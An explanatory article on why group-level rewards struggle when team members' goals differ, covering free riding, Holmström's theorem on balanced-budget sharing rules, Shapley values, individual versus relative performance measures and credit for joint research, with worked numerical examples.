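# Incentivising teams whose members hold different goals: why group-level rewards often fail

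## What a team reward is and what it means for members to have different goals

A team reward is pay, or some other benefit, that depends on what a whole group produces rather than on any one member's measured work. Examples include profit-sharing plans, a crew's bonus for finishing a building early, and law partners' shares of their firm's yearly fees. Employers have an obvious reason to pay this way when nobody can tell who did what. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) give removal crews and large research units as examples in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of the economics of group incentives. But people who share the proceeds of their work tend to do less of it than would be best for them all, and they may also disagree about what the work is for.

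### Effort, output and sharing rules

The standard model goes back to Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), and Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) sets it out compactly. A team has two or more members. Each chooses a level of effort, a number from zero upwards, and their efforts together produce a joint output, x, measured in money. The cost of a member's effort is the smallest payment that would persuade them to make it. Each member ends up with their pay minus this cost.

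The person who sets the reward, the designer, may be an employer, or the members themselves may agree on terms beforehand and act as the designer. The designer sees only x, so each member's effort is hidden. Economists call the resulting difficulty moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a person with cover has less reason to be careful.

If the designer can see only the joint output, x, pay can depend only on x. A sharing rule specifies each member's payment at every level of x. Payments can be negative, in which case they are fines. The rule has a balanced budget if the payments add up to exactly x at every level of x, so that the team never throws money away or receives any from outside.

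Efforts are efficient when they maximise the surplus, which is joint output minus all the members' costs. Members can pass money among themselves, so the size of the surplus can be considered separately from how it is divided. Border shows that if efforts don't maximise the surplus, or if some of the output is not distributed, another arrangement would leave every member better off.

The usual prediction of what the members will actually do is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no member would gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium may be inefficient, and there may be more than one.

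### The equal-shares example

Suppose joint output is 100 times the sum of the members' efforts, and each member's cost is 50 times the square of their own effort. At effort a, a little more effort raises output at a rate of 100 and cost at a rate of 100a, so more effort is worthwhile until a reaches 1. The efficient effort is therefore 1 for every member. At that level, each member adds 100 to output at a cost of 50, so a team of n members has a surplus of 50n.

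When n members split the output equally, extra effort still costs each member 100a per unit but brings them only 100/n, because the other members receive the rest. Each member therefore chooses an effort of 1/n, where the two amounts are equal. Because output is the sum of the members' contributions, this is their best choice whatever the others do.

In a team of two, each member can be tempted to cut back. If both start at effort 1, output is 200, each receives 100, and each is 50 ahead after costs. Suppose one of them then cuts back to 1/2. That member's cost falls from 50 to 12.5, so their gain from withdrawing, meaning what they save or enjoy privately before any change in pay, is 37.5. Output drops by 50, but their own pay drops by only 25, so they finish with 62.5 and their colleague with 25. The colleague has the same incentive to cut back, and once both have done so, each has 37.5,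 which is less than the 50 they started with.

| Members | Effort of each under equal shares | Joint output under equal shares | Surplus under equal shares | Surplus at efficient effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 100 | 87.5 | 200 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 100 | 95 | 500 |

Joint output stays at 100 however many people join the team. A team of two obtains 75 per cent of the surplus it could have had, and a team of ten obtains 19 per cent.

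This is free riding. Members work less because they get the full benefit of the effort they save but share the lost output with the team. A free rider may still do some work, as in the ten-person team, where each member puts in a tenth of the efficient effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* places free riding among the collective action problems, which economists, political scientists, evolutionary biologists and moral philosophers all study.

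The numbers depend on the formulas, but the direction of the effect of team size depends less on them. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer observes only joint output, and that data from the US Current Population Survey fit this result. Holmström proved that no sharing rule with a balanced budget, whether equal or unequal, makes efficient effort an equilibrium.

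### Two senses of "team"

In ordinary speech, a team is any group of people who work together, whatever each of them wants. Economists have also used the word in a much narrower sense. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, introduced the team as "a particularly simple form of organization", a first step towards studying organisations in general. Marschak and Roy Radner developed the idea into a book, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Under Radner's (2018) definition in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, a team's members have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information.

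Ui (2008) remarks in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* that people in an organisation typically differ in the actions they control, the information they have and their goals, and that Marschak and Radner kept only the differences in actions and information. This leaves a problem of coordination. Two salespeople who both want the firm to prosper may still promise the last item in stock to different customers, because neither knows what the other has done. Better rules for sharing information would help here, but a bonus would not.

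The assumption of a common goal matters even for questions unrelated to pay. Ui points out that more information always helps people who share a goal but can leave people with different goals worse off.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, connected the two senses. He observed that employees may not share the aims of the head of the organisation, so the head must find pay rules under which they behave as if they did. He compared two familiar schemes. Under the first, a worker receives a wage for making the right decision and loses the job otherwise. This penalises only the person who erred, but the head must know what everyone did and what everyone should have done. Under the second, profit sharing, each employee receives a fixed salary plus a fraction of the organisation's payoff. The head needs to know very little, but when one employee makes a poor decision, all of them bear the loss.

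Perhaps surprisingly, profit sharing works perfectly in Groves's setting, and any positive fraction will do. His employees care about their pay and nothing else, and one decision is no more trouble to them than another. Take a team that must choose between two suppliers. The supplier that makes x largest also makes one per cent of x largest, so a member with a one per cent share will choose correctly. Groves himself noted that the size of the share probably matters in practice, and set the matter aside as outside his method. (He then went on to a harder case, in which the head depends on what managers report, and constructed compensation rules for it.)

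So sharing the output does not by itself spoil anyone's incentives. The size of the share matters when a member cares about something besides pay, such as the effort in the equal-shares example. Ui shows that the members of a firm with equal shares act like a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, with the common goal of maximising x/n minus everybody's costs. Ten people who split their output equally therefore act like a team that values a dollar of output at ten cents.

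### Four ways in which goals can differ

Even when all members have the same tastes, as in the example, their goals can differ, and this is the mildest form of difference. Border assumes that each member cares only about their own effort and pay, so each would like the others to do more of the work. If one of two members puts in 1/2 and the other puts in 1, the outcome is worth 62.5 to the first and 25 to the second, so they would disagree about who should put in less.

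Members may also all prefer more output to less but differ in how much they would give up to get it. The sharing rule itself can cause this difference. If one of the two members in the example receives four fifths of the output and the other one fifth, they choose efforts of 0.8 and 0.2, and the surplus is 66, compared with 75 under equal shares. The difference can also have a cause other than pay, as when a founder cares far more about the firm's success than a temporary worker does.

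A private aim is something a member values that adds nothing to joint output. An engineer may want to try out a new programming language, or a manager to have a larger department. People with private aims may work long hours, but on the wrong thing. Groves expected such aims among employees far down a hierarchy, particularly where leaders lack the information to monitor them. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes the economist Oliver Williamson on the related idea of "subgoal pursuit", in which managers manipulate the system to promote their own interests, generally by distorting what they report. Subgoal pursuit involves both hidden effort and hidden information, which is anything a member knows and the designer does not, such as the member's costs, skills or preferences.

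Finally, members may rank the possible outcomes differently. Gibbons gives the example of a business school whose dean wins over a working majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. The professors on the losing side could be as hard-working as anyone, but they want a different school. Gibbons takes this view of organisations from Richard Cyert and James March, whose *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes the firm as a coalition without a consistent set of shared goals. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not", they wrote. If they are right, somebody has to decide what counts as "joint output" before anyone can share it.

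One person can have several of these differences at once, and they can be hard to tell apart. A professor who wants more colleagues in finance might be pursuing a private aim or might believe that finance is the school's purpose. The distinction still matters to whoever designs the reward, because a larger share of the output gives a free rider a reason to work harder but may not motivate someone who thinks the team is making the wrong thing.

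Members do not always care only about themselves. Fleckinger and colleagues review models in which people care how their pay compares with a colleague's. In these models, collective pay is the employer's best choice if people dislike inequality strongly enough, while people who enjoy being ahead respond better to pay that rewards outdoing a colleague.

### Three meanings of "fail"

Whether a team reward has failed depends on what it is compared with. One standard is efficient effort. Equal shares fail by that standard in the example, because two members produce a surplus of 75 when efficient effort would produce 100, and ten members produce 95 when it would produce 500. Holmström's theorem concerns failure in this sense. A scheme can fall short of this demanding standard and still be the best one available.

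Team rewards can also be compared with individual pay, under which each member's reward depends on their own measured work. If the designer in the example could see each member's effort and paid 100 per unit of it, every member would choose an effort of 1, so the team reward falls short by this standard too. But that result assumes that effort is measured perfectly and that output is the sum of the members' contributions. Fleckinger and colleagues analyse a model with two workers and find that when each one's effort makes the other's more productive, collective pay is the cheapest way for an employer to get both to work. The employer then loses nothing by being unable to tell their contributions apart. But collective pay can also create a second equilibrium in which neither works because each expects the other not to.

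Team rewards can also affect members differently. The same survey cites a study by Hansen (1997) of service representatives at financial institutions who moved from individual to team rewards. Performance fell among the more able representatives and rose among the less able.

The last comparison is with fixed pay, a salary that does not vary with output. The members in the equal-shares example dislike effort and would get nothing for it under a salary, so they would choose zero effort and produce no surplus. With equal shares, they produce a surplus of 75 or 95. It would therefore be a mistake for the ten-member team to replace its profit-sharing plan with a salary, even though its members put in less than the efficient effort under the plan.

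Fixed pay compares better with team rewards outside the equal-shares example. Gibbons quotes Holmström's 2017 judgement, made after 25 years of work on incentives, that it is typically best to avoid strong financial incentives inside firms and sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. Holmström was speaking of performance pay in general, of which team rewards are only one form. A team reward does worse than a salary only if it discourages people from doing something they would have done anyway or encourages them to do something harmful. Neither can happen in the equal-shares example, where members work only for money and have only one kind of work.

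## Why joint output is hard to attribute to individuals

An employer who could see what each person adds to joint output would have less need for a team reward. In the equal-shares example, paying members 100 per unit of effort was enough to make them all work efficiently. Many employers can measure only the group's output, so they pay the group.

Some employers do better to pay the group even when they could measure individuals. Fleckinger and colleagues give the example of two retailers who sell different products for one manufacturer. If the products go together, one retailer's promotion also brings customers to the other, and pay based on both retailers' sales gives each a reason to consider that benefit. If the products compete, promotion takes customers away from the other retailer, and the manufacturer does better to reward each for outselling the other. The manufacturer can pay each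 retailer for its own sales alone without loss only if neither affects the other's sales and the same chance events don't affect both.

### Two men and a load of cargo

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that the work itself can make individual contributions hard to identify. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into trucks. The total weight they load in a day is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much each man contributed. If neither could lift a crate alone, it isn't even clear what one man's share of the weight would mean.

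They called this team production. It uses several types of resources, and its product is "not a sum of separable outputs of each cooperating resource". In the equal-shares example, by contrast, output is a sum of separate contributions that the designer can't see. With the cargo, even a perfect record of how hard each person pulled would not settle how to divide the credit.

Alchian and Demsetz proposed watching the work instead of the output. One person specialises as a monitor, who observes how the others behave, adjusts their pay, and hires and fires. To give the monitor a reason to work, they proposed that the monitor pay the others agreed amounts and keep the residual, meaning whatever is left of the output. A monitor who lets people slack then bears the loss. They argued that this is why the classical firm has a boss who keeps the profits.

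The argument assumes that the monitor can learn something useful by watching, and that monitoring costs less than the output it saves. This is plausible for handling cargo but less so for research, where an idle hour and a productive one can look the same. Fleckinger and colleagues add that the theory doesn't explain why corporations are owned by outside shareholders, who know too little about daily operations to judge anyone's work well. Holmström gave the owner a different role that doesn't require monitoring.

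### Why contributions need not add up

A natural way to credit a team member is to compare the team's output with and without their work. The difference is the member's marginal contribution. If two people produce 100 together, each person's marginal contribution is 100 minus what the other would have produced alone.

| How the two people's work combines | Marginal contribution of each | Sum of the two | Joint output |
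|---|---|---|---|
| Each produces 50 separately | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| The job takes both of them | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Either could do the whole job alone | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When a job needs two people, each can truthfully claim that nothing would have been produced without them. A designer who paid each person the output that would be lost without them would owe 200 from an output of 100. When either person could do the job alone, losing one of them would not reduce the output, so the same rule would pay both nothing. Better records would not help, because every number in the table is already exact.

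Whether marginal contributions sum to more or less than the output depends on how the members' work fits together. If each person's work adds less the more the others have done, marginal contributions sum to at most the output. Suppose the team is built up one person at a time. The increases sum to the whole output, and each person adds at least as much on joining as they add to the complete team. If people's work instead makes their colleagues' work more valuable, which is often the reason for having a team, marginal contributions sum to more than the output, and this is a problem for the designer.

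### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a way of dividing a team's output among its members so that the shares always sum to the total. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, dates it to 1953 and calls it a central solution concept in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together. If members join the team one at a time, each member's Shapley value is the increase in output when they join, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

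Suppose that in a team of three, A together with either B or C produces 100, and B and C produce nothing without A. The three can arrive in six possible orders. In four of them A comes second or third, joins at least one partner, and gets credit for the whole 100. In the order A, B, C the credit goes to B, and in the order A, C, B it goes to C. Averaged over the six orders, A's Shapley value is two thirds of the output, about 66.7, while B and C get one sixth each, about 16.7. Marginal contributions in the full team would give A all the credit, since the team could lose either B or C without losing any output.

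The case for calling the Shapley value fair is that it is the only rule for dividing output that meets three requirements, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists. First, members in interchangeable positions receive the same amount. Second, if the team plays two games at once, each member's share of the combined game is the sum of their shares in the separate games. Third, the members who contribute receive, in total, exactly what they can jointly produce, so nothing is left over and a member who never adds anything gets nothing. This last requirement is called "efficiency", a misleading name here because it concerns only whether the shares use up the output, not whether members put in the efficient effort.

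They may not. Suppose that turning up for work costs A, B and C 10 each, and that the designer can see who came and pays Shapley values to those present. If only A and B came, they would receive 50 each, and the surplus would be 100 minus 20, or 80. But C can get 16.7 by coming too, at a cost of 10, so C comes. Output stays at 100 and the surplus falls to 70. C's pay comes out of B's share, which drops from 50 to 16.7. (A gains from having two potential partners instead of one.)

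Shapley shares can also produce too little work. Take the job that needs two people and yields 100, and let the work cost one of them 60 and the other 20. The job is worth doing, since it leaves a surplus of 20. The Shapley value gives each person 50, so the one whose cost is 60 stays at home and nothing gets done. A split of 70 and 30 would get both of them to work, but the formula looks only at output and takes no account of what the work costs. (An uneven split is enough here because each person either works or doesn't. When effort can vary by degrees, Holmström's theorem applies and no split will do.)

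Fairness and incentives depend on different comparisons. A member has the right incentive if their pay rises by a full dollar for every dollar their work adds to the actual team's output. The Shapley value, which is meant to divide output fairly, averages the member's contribution over hypothetical smaller teams, so it can be higher or lower than what they add to the actual team.

### Paying people for the difference they make

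Marginal contributions make the right comparison, and when returns diminish they never add up to more than the total output, so a designer can reward them in full. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, 2013) studies people who divide a fixed amount of time among several projects, such as answering questions on a web forum or writing papers with different co-authors. Each project's value goes entirely to those who worked on it. If every participant receives at least their marginal contribution to each project, any equilibrium produces at least half of the greatest possible value. When returns diminish, Shapley shares meet this condition, and so do shares proportional to the quality of each person's work, provided the project's value depends on total quality.

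The proof starts from the fact that, in equilibrium, nobody gains by switching to their part in the best possible plan. Anyone who switched alone would receive at least the value their new work added. Because returns diminish, these additions, summed over everyone, are at least the gap between the best value and the current one. People's total current pay must therefore be at least as large as that gap. Total current pay equals the current value, so the current value is at least half of the best.

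Half of the best outcome is the worst-case guarantee, and Bachrach and colleagues found almost 95 per cent for one natural family of value functions. The result is of limited use for team rewards because it assumes that participants have a fixed amount of time and no reason to leave it idle, so they decide only where to work. When effort is costly and its cost rises more than proportionally, equilibria still achieve a constant fraction of the best outcome, however many people take part. If the cost is strictly proportional to effort, that fraction can shrink as the number of people grows.

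Computer scientists who train several artificial agents to work together call this problem credit assignment. A common remedy, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000, is the difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score it would have had if the agent had been absent or had taken a default action. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises the agent's reward raises the team's score by the same amount. The agents' rewards don't have to add up to the team's score, because rewards in training are only numbers and the designer can hand out 200 points for a result worth 100. The hard part is calculating what the score would have been otherwise. Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, had a neural network estimate it by averaging over the other actions an agent might have taken. The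 simpler practice of giving every agent the same reward persists. For example, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to write and code together on a joint reward.

### Attribution as a problem of evidence

An employer usually can't compute anyone's marginal contribution, but may have clues, such as a supervisor's impression of who works hard or a log of who was at their desk. Even an unreliable clue can be worth putting into a contract. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows that, in a model of one employer and one worker, any additional information about the worker's effort, however imperfect, allows a contract that is better for both.

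The exact condition, now called the informativeness principle, concerns what a clue adds to what the employer already knows. Write e for effort, x for output and y for the clue. The clue is worthless if the probability of each pair of values splits into two factors,

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x),

so that, once x is known, the chance of any particular y is the same whatever the effort was. In every other case the clue has value. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, illustrates this with insurance against burglary. Careful householders have fewer break-ins, but suppose their care has no effect on how much a burglar takes. The policy should then make them bear a fixed part of the loss when a break-in happens, and it should cover the rest in full, because the size of the loss reveals nothing more about how careful they were.

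A noisy individual measure can usefully supplement a team measure, because rewarding team success alone can be expensive. Suppose that everyone else on a team works, and the project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the remaining member works and 0.6 if that member shirks. Working costs the member 10. The employer can't impose fines, and the member cares only about average pay. If the employer pays a bonus only for success, the bonus has to be 50, because working raises the chance of getting it by 0.2. The employer then pays 40 on average, four times the member's cost of working.

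The employer can also use a supervisor's impression of the member, which is good with probability 0.7 if the member works and 0.4 if not, independently of how the project turns out. If the employer pays the bonus only when the project succeeds and the impression is good, the chance of payment is 0.56 with work and 0.24 without. The difference is 0.32, so a bonus of 31.25 is enough. The average payment falls by more than half, to 17.50, even though the supervisor misjudges a hard worker three times in ten.

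The clue also changes what the team's result implies about the member. Success on its own counts in the member's favour, but success with a bad impression counts against them, because its probability is 0.24 if they work and 0.36 if they shirk. The best guess is then that colleagues were responsible for the success. Holmström remarks that it is strange for the best contract to follow this kind of reasoning. In the model, the employer already knows that the worker will respond to the contract by working, so there is no need to infer effort from the results. Pay still has to depend on the results as if they were evidence of effort, because that makes working worthwhile.

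As already noted, measuring individuals saves the employer nothing when two workers make each other more productive. But Fleckinger and colleagues report an objection by Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021), who point out that this result assumes the workers will settle on the equilibrium in which both work. Individual measures become useful again if the employer wants to rule out the equilibrium in which neither works.

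### Comparing members with one another

A colleague's results can also help to show how much of a person's performance was luck. For example, two traders in the same market will both do well in a boom. Relative performance evaluation therefore pays people according to how they did compared with others. Fleckinger and colleagues mention the water regulator in the United Kingdom, which uses statistical models of the whole industry to help set each company's price cap.

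Holmström's lecture includes a formula from which one can work out the gain. Suppose a worker's measured output is effort plus luck, and pay consists of a salary plus a fraction α of measured output. The best fraction is

α = 1 / (1 + r · σ² · c″),

where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and c″ is the rate at which further effort becomes more costly. If the three multiply to 1, the worker should get 50 cents of each extra dollar. Now suppose a colleague's luck is equally variable and has a correlation of 0.8 with the worker's own. Subtracting 0.8 times the colleague's output from the worker's removes 64 per cent of the variance. The best fraction rises to about 74 cents, and the worker puts in more effort.

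Subtracting too much of a colleague's output from a person's own makes the measure of that person's performance noisier. With a correlation of only 0.3, subtracting all of the colleague's output increases the variance by 40 per cent, while subtracting 30 per cent of it, the best share, reduces the variance by only 9 per cent. If the two people's luck is unrelated, the comparison adds only noise. If one tends to have good luck when the other has bad, it is best to pay them for succeeding together, since luck is then unlikely to explain a joint success. The abstract of *Moral Hazard in Teams* concludes that "Competition per se is worthless", since comparison is useful only for the information it yields.

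Tournaments, which give a prize to whoever comes first, use only the ranking of performances. That can be an advantage when it is easier to tell who did better than to measure how well anyone did. A ranking might also help a team that shares its entire output. Fleckinger and colleagues cite 2009 work by Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer, who designed a contest within a partnership that leads to efficient effort using rankings alone. *How to share it out* (2017) examines whether a noisy ranking of efforts could still do this when some members know something about the project's productivity that the others don't.

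### What individual measures can spoil

People change what they do once their pay depends on a measure, and in a team, helping each other may be among the first things they stop doing. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, describes two salespeople who share a territory. They may sell more by cooperating, but each person's sales then become a less accurate measure of their own effort. If the firm responds by basing each person's pay on how their sales compare with the other's, neither has any reason to help, and each gains when the other does badly.

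In Itoh's model, the employer can either encourage workers to help each other or compare their results. Paying each worker partly for the other's results encourages help but exposes both to more risk. Help also lets the recipient put less effort into their own task. This is an advantage when each extra hour is harder than the last, as with monotonous work, because the employer has to pay most for the final hours. The employer should encourage help if the correlation between the workers' luck is below a certain threshold and compare their results if it is above. The threshold is higher when the workers mind risk less and when their tasks are similar.

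In Itoh's *Incentives to Help in Multi-agent Situations* (1991), where each worker divides effort between their own task and other people's, the employer wants either strict specialisation or substantial teamwork. A firm that adds a token team bonus to its individual bonuses may therefore do worse than it would with either.

Workers who compete can also damage one another's work. In a tournament, lowering a rival's result by ten units improves a worker's chances as much as raising their own by ten, and it may be easier. A larger prize encourages both effort and sabotage. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that firms which reward workers relative to one another should narrow the gap between winners and losers, even though this weakens incentives, because it also reduces uncooperative behaviour. This is an economic reason for a policy that personnel managers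 usually defend on grounds of harmony.

Team members may sabotage each other even without a tournament. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* considers members who undermine their colleagues so that the owner will choose a reward structure that suits them better. The owner can do better by committing to pay everyone the same, even when members differ in ability and contribution, because this removes the motive for sabotage. Paying workers for outdoing each other can also lead to collusion, since they can agree to put in less effort.

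Finally, people neglect whatever the measure leaves out. Holmström's lecture describes a salesperson whose sales the firm can count exactly but whose effect on the firm's reputation it can hardly measure. If the two tasks compete for time, a high commission on sales draws effort away from reputation, so the firm should set the commission lower than it would for sales alone. When the tasks compete fully and the firm has no measure of reputation, the best commission is zero. The salesperson will still do as much work as they don't mind doing, and has no reason to favour either task.

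Holmström's main example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' performance daily and rewarded them for selling extra products to existing customers. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation.

This qualifies the informativeness principle, which Holmström proved for a worker with a single kind of effort. In that case, more information about the worker's effort can only help. In a team, individual measures miss much of what members do for one another, such as answering questions or catching mistakes. An accurate measure of part of the job can then leave the team worse off than no measure at all.

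### Credit for joint research

Research teams face most of these difficulties at once. Nobody can easily see how hard a colleague is thinking, and an idea may fail however hard everyone works. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, models a group of researchers who each divide their time between a joint project and safe work elsewhere. They don't know whether the project can succeed. If it can, a breakthrough arrives at a random time, and it tends to come sooner the more they work on the project. The longer they go without one, the more pessimistic they become, until they give up.

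Equal credit leads researchers to work too little and give up too soon, because each benefits from a colleague's breakthrough. Giving all the credit to whoever makes the breakthrough leads them to stay too long with a failing project, for fear that someone else will succeed first. Wu found that the efficient contract lies between the two. It gives the others just enough credit to leave them as well off as they would have been doing their outside work, and gives the rest to the person who made the breakthrough.

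Suppose three researchers could each earn 10 elsewhere, and one of them makes a breakthrough that gives the group 100 to divide. That researcher gets 80 and the other two get 10 each. The breakthrough raises the group's total from 30 to 100, and its maker receives that full marginal contribution, earning 70 more than outside work would have paid. The others neither gain nor lose by it, so nobody has a reason to wait for a colleague's success or to dread it.

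The contract can divide the whole reward without any information about effort because it uses who made the breakthrough as well as the size of the output. Wu shows that if a contract can't depend on who made the breakthrough, it is enough to know how much effort each person was making when the breakthrough came. Researchers who were all working equally hard then receive equal credit, which may be easier for them to accept.

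Wu's result does not extend to researchers whose research time differs in productivity. The bonus can then suit only the most productive, and the others will not stop at the right time. The model also assumes that a single breakthrough solves the problem. Many joint papers instead combine small additions by several people, each worth little without the rest, and credit for these is as hard to divide as it is for loading the cargo.

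## Holmström's theorem on sharing output within a team

Holmström proved in 1982 that, under fairly ordinary conditions, a designer who sees only a team's joint output can't split it in a way that makes everyone work efficiently, even if the split doesn't have to be fair or reflect what anyone did. Dividing credit would matter less if such a split existed.

### What the theorem states

Border, whose notes fill gaps in Holmström's own proof, states the theorem for a team that meets these conditions:

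- There are at least two members, and each chooses an effort from zero upwards.
- An extra dollar is always worth the same to a member, whatever their pay or effort. Economists call this utility linear in money.
- Joint output depends only on the members' efforts, not on luck. It rises smoothly with each member's effort, and the returns to effort never increase.
- Each member's cost also rises smoothly with effort, and further effort never becomes cheaper.
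- Efficient effort is above zero for every member, and it produces a positive surplus.
- Pay depends only on joint output.
- The budget balances at every level of output.

No sharing rule then makes the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium. If all the members start at their efficient efforts, at least one can gain by changing their own effort.

The theorem holds even if members have different costs and add different amounts to output. It also holds whatever form the sharing rule takes, whether it gives members unequal shares, pays a bonus at a target or imposes fines of any size.

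### The argument from the last dollar of output

A short argument covers the rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. Take any member at the efficient point. Let m be the rate at which output rises with that member's effort, and c the rate at which their cost rises. Efficiency requires

m = c,

because otherwise a little more or a little less effort would increase the surplus. The member, however, compares the cost with their own pay. If they receive a fraction s of the last dollar of output, a little more effort raises their pay at the rate s · m. They will stay at the efficient effort only if

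s · m = c.

Both equations can hold only if s is 1, so the member must receive the whole of the last dollar. The same is true of every other member. But under a balanced budget the team pays out one dollar for each dollar of output, so the members' fractions sum to 1, and two or more members can't each have a fraction of 1.

Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, proves the theorem this way and states it only for differentiable contracts, under which pay changes smoothly. Border calls the same argument a "fake proof" of the general theorem. Many real rewards have jumps, such as a bonus that a building crew receives only if it finishes on time. At a jump, "a fraction of the last dollar" has no meaning, since missing the target by one dollar may cost a member thousands. A designer might hope to use such a jump to punish even the smallest lapse.

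Suppose two members in the equal-shares example try this. They agree that if output falls below the efficient level of 200, the first will pay the second a fine of a million. The first will be careful not to cut back. But the second can collect the million by reducing their own effort from 1 to 0.99, which lowers output to 199. If the second pays the fine instead, the first has the same incentive to cut back. To deter both, the rule would have to fine both, and then the money would have to leave the team.

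### The general proof

The general proof extends this reasoning to every possible rule. Suppose output falls by a small amount, d, from its level under the efficient efforts. Any one member could have caused exactly this fall by cutting back alone, because every member was making some effort and output varies continuously with effort. The designer sees only the output and can't tell who cut back, so the payments must be the same whoever was responsible.

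Let Gᵢ(d) be member i's gain from withdrawing, which here is the cost they save by cutting back far enough to lower output by d. Let Pᵢ(d) be the pay they lose when output falls by d. If the efficient efforts are an equilibrium, nobody can profit from cutting back, so

Pᵢ(d) ≥ Gᵢ(d) for every member i.

Now add up these inequalities. The payments sum to the output both before and after the fall, so the members' losses of pay sum to exactly d. It follows that

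G₁(d) + G₂(d) + … + Gₙ(d) ≤ d.

But each gain is almost as large as d. At the efficient point, the last bit of effort costs a member as much as it adds to output, so a member who cuts back slightly saves effort worth nearly as much as the output lost. As d shrinks, the ratio of each gain to d approaches 1, so the n gains sum to nearly n times d. But by the inequality they can sum to no more than d, which is impossible even in a team of two once each gain exceeds half of d.

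The argument uses the payments at only two levels of output, so it holds whether pay changes smoothly or jumps between them. It also holds however large the fines are, because a balanced budget turns one member's fine into another's income. The designer can't identify who cut back, so one lapse requires penalising all n members, but the fall in output reduces total pay by only enough for one penalty.

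### Comparing gains with lost output

The inequality in the proof also gives a test for whether any balanced rule can work in a particular team. For every fall in output that each member could have caused alone, the members' gains from withdrawing must total no more than the output lost.

Legros and Matthews (1993) proved that passing the test is also enough. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, gives a rule for two members that shows why and extends to larger teams. When output falls by d, the rule deducts from each member's pay what that member would gain by cutting back. If these deductions sum to less than d, the remainder is divided equally. The deductions then sum to d, so the budget balances, and everyone loses at least as much as they would gain by cutting back. Members also gain nothing by working harder than the efficient level, because the extra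 cost would be at least as large as the extra output.

In the equal-shares example, where efficient effort is 1, the comparison looks like this:

| Fall in output | Effort of the member who cut back | One member's gain | Sum of gains, two members | Sum of gains, ten members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1.99 | 9.95 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 19 | 95 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 375 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 500 |

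With two members, the gains exceed the lost output for every fall smaller than 100 and equal it at 100, when one member stops work altogether. A balanced rule could therefore keep either member from stopping work, but it couldn't keep both from slacking a little. With ten members, the gains exceed the lost output for a fall of any size.

In other teams, a balanced rule can get everyone to work. Suppose that two people each either work or stay at home, and that each adds 50 to output by working, at a cost of 20. If one stays at home, the team loses 50, which is more than the 40 obtained by adding up what each person would save by staying at home. Equal shares are enough here, since a person who stays at home saves 20 but loses 25 in pay. If working costs 30 instead, it is still efficient for both to work, but the savings now sum to 60, which exceeds the 50 lost, so no balanced rule can get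 both to work.

The test can also show that a suitable rule exists when equal shares fail. Suppose one of the two people saves 35 by staying at home and the other saves 10. Under equal shares, the first stays at home because that loses them only 25 in pay. But the two savings sum to 45, less than the 50 of output lost, so a suitable rule exists. The two could split the full output of 100 equally but, if output fell to 50, deduct 37.5 from the first person's pay and 12.5 from the second's. Whoever stayed at home would then lose 2.5 more than they saved.

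### What the theorem does not say

The theorem rules out a Nash equilibrium at the efficient efforts, but a team that shares its output can still have an equilibrium at other efforts. In the equal-shares example, each of n members makes an effort of 1/n in equilibrium. People sometimes summarise the theorem by saying that a team can't have a balanced budget, a Nash equilibrium and efficiency all at once. This is correct, but it can suggest that a team which shares its output has no equilibrium.

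The theorem doesn't predict that members will do nothing, either. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) credits Holmström with proving that, when members share output equally, "the unique Nash equilibrium involves all members exerting minimal effort". His theorem covers every balanced rule, not just equal shares, and it doesn't establish how many equilibria there are or how much effort members make in them. Minimal effort is the right prediction only in special cases. For example, if each unit of effort adds 100 to output and costs the member who makes it 60, two members who share equally each receive 50 per unit, so neither will work. The paper also concludes that communication can't solve the free-rider problem, which is more defensible and doesn't depend on minimal effort. Even if the members promise one another to make the efficient efforts, at least one of them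 gains by breaking the promise.

Nor does the theorem show that sharing output is worse than fixed pay. It compares sharing only with an ideal, and in the equal-shares example salaries fall even further short of it. Suppose that the members in that example receive constant fractions s₁, …, sₙ of the output. Each then makes an effort equal to their fraction, and the surplus is

100 − 50 · (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

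The surplus is largest, at 95, when the ten members receive equal shares of the output. If nine members instead receive salaries and the tenth keeps whatever is left, the tenth works efficiently, the others do nothing and the surplus is 50. Both arrangements balance the budget.

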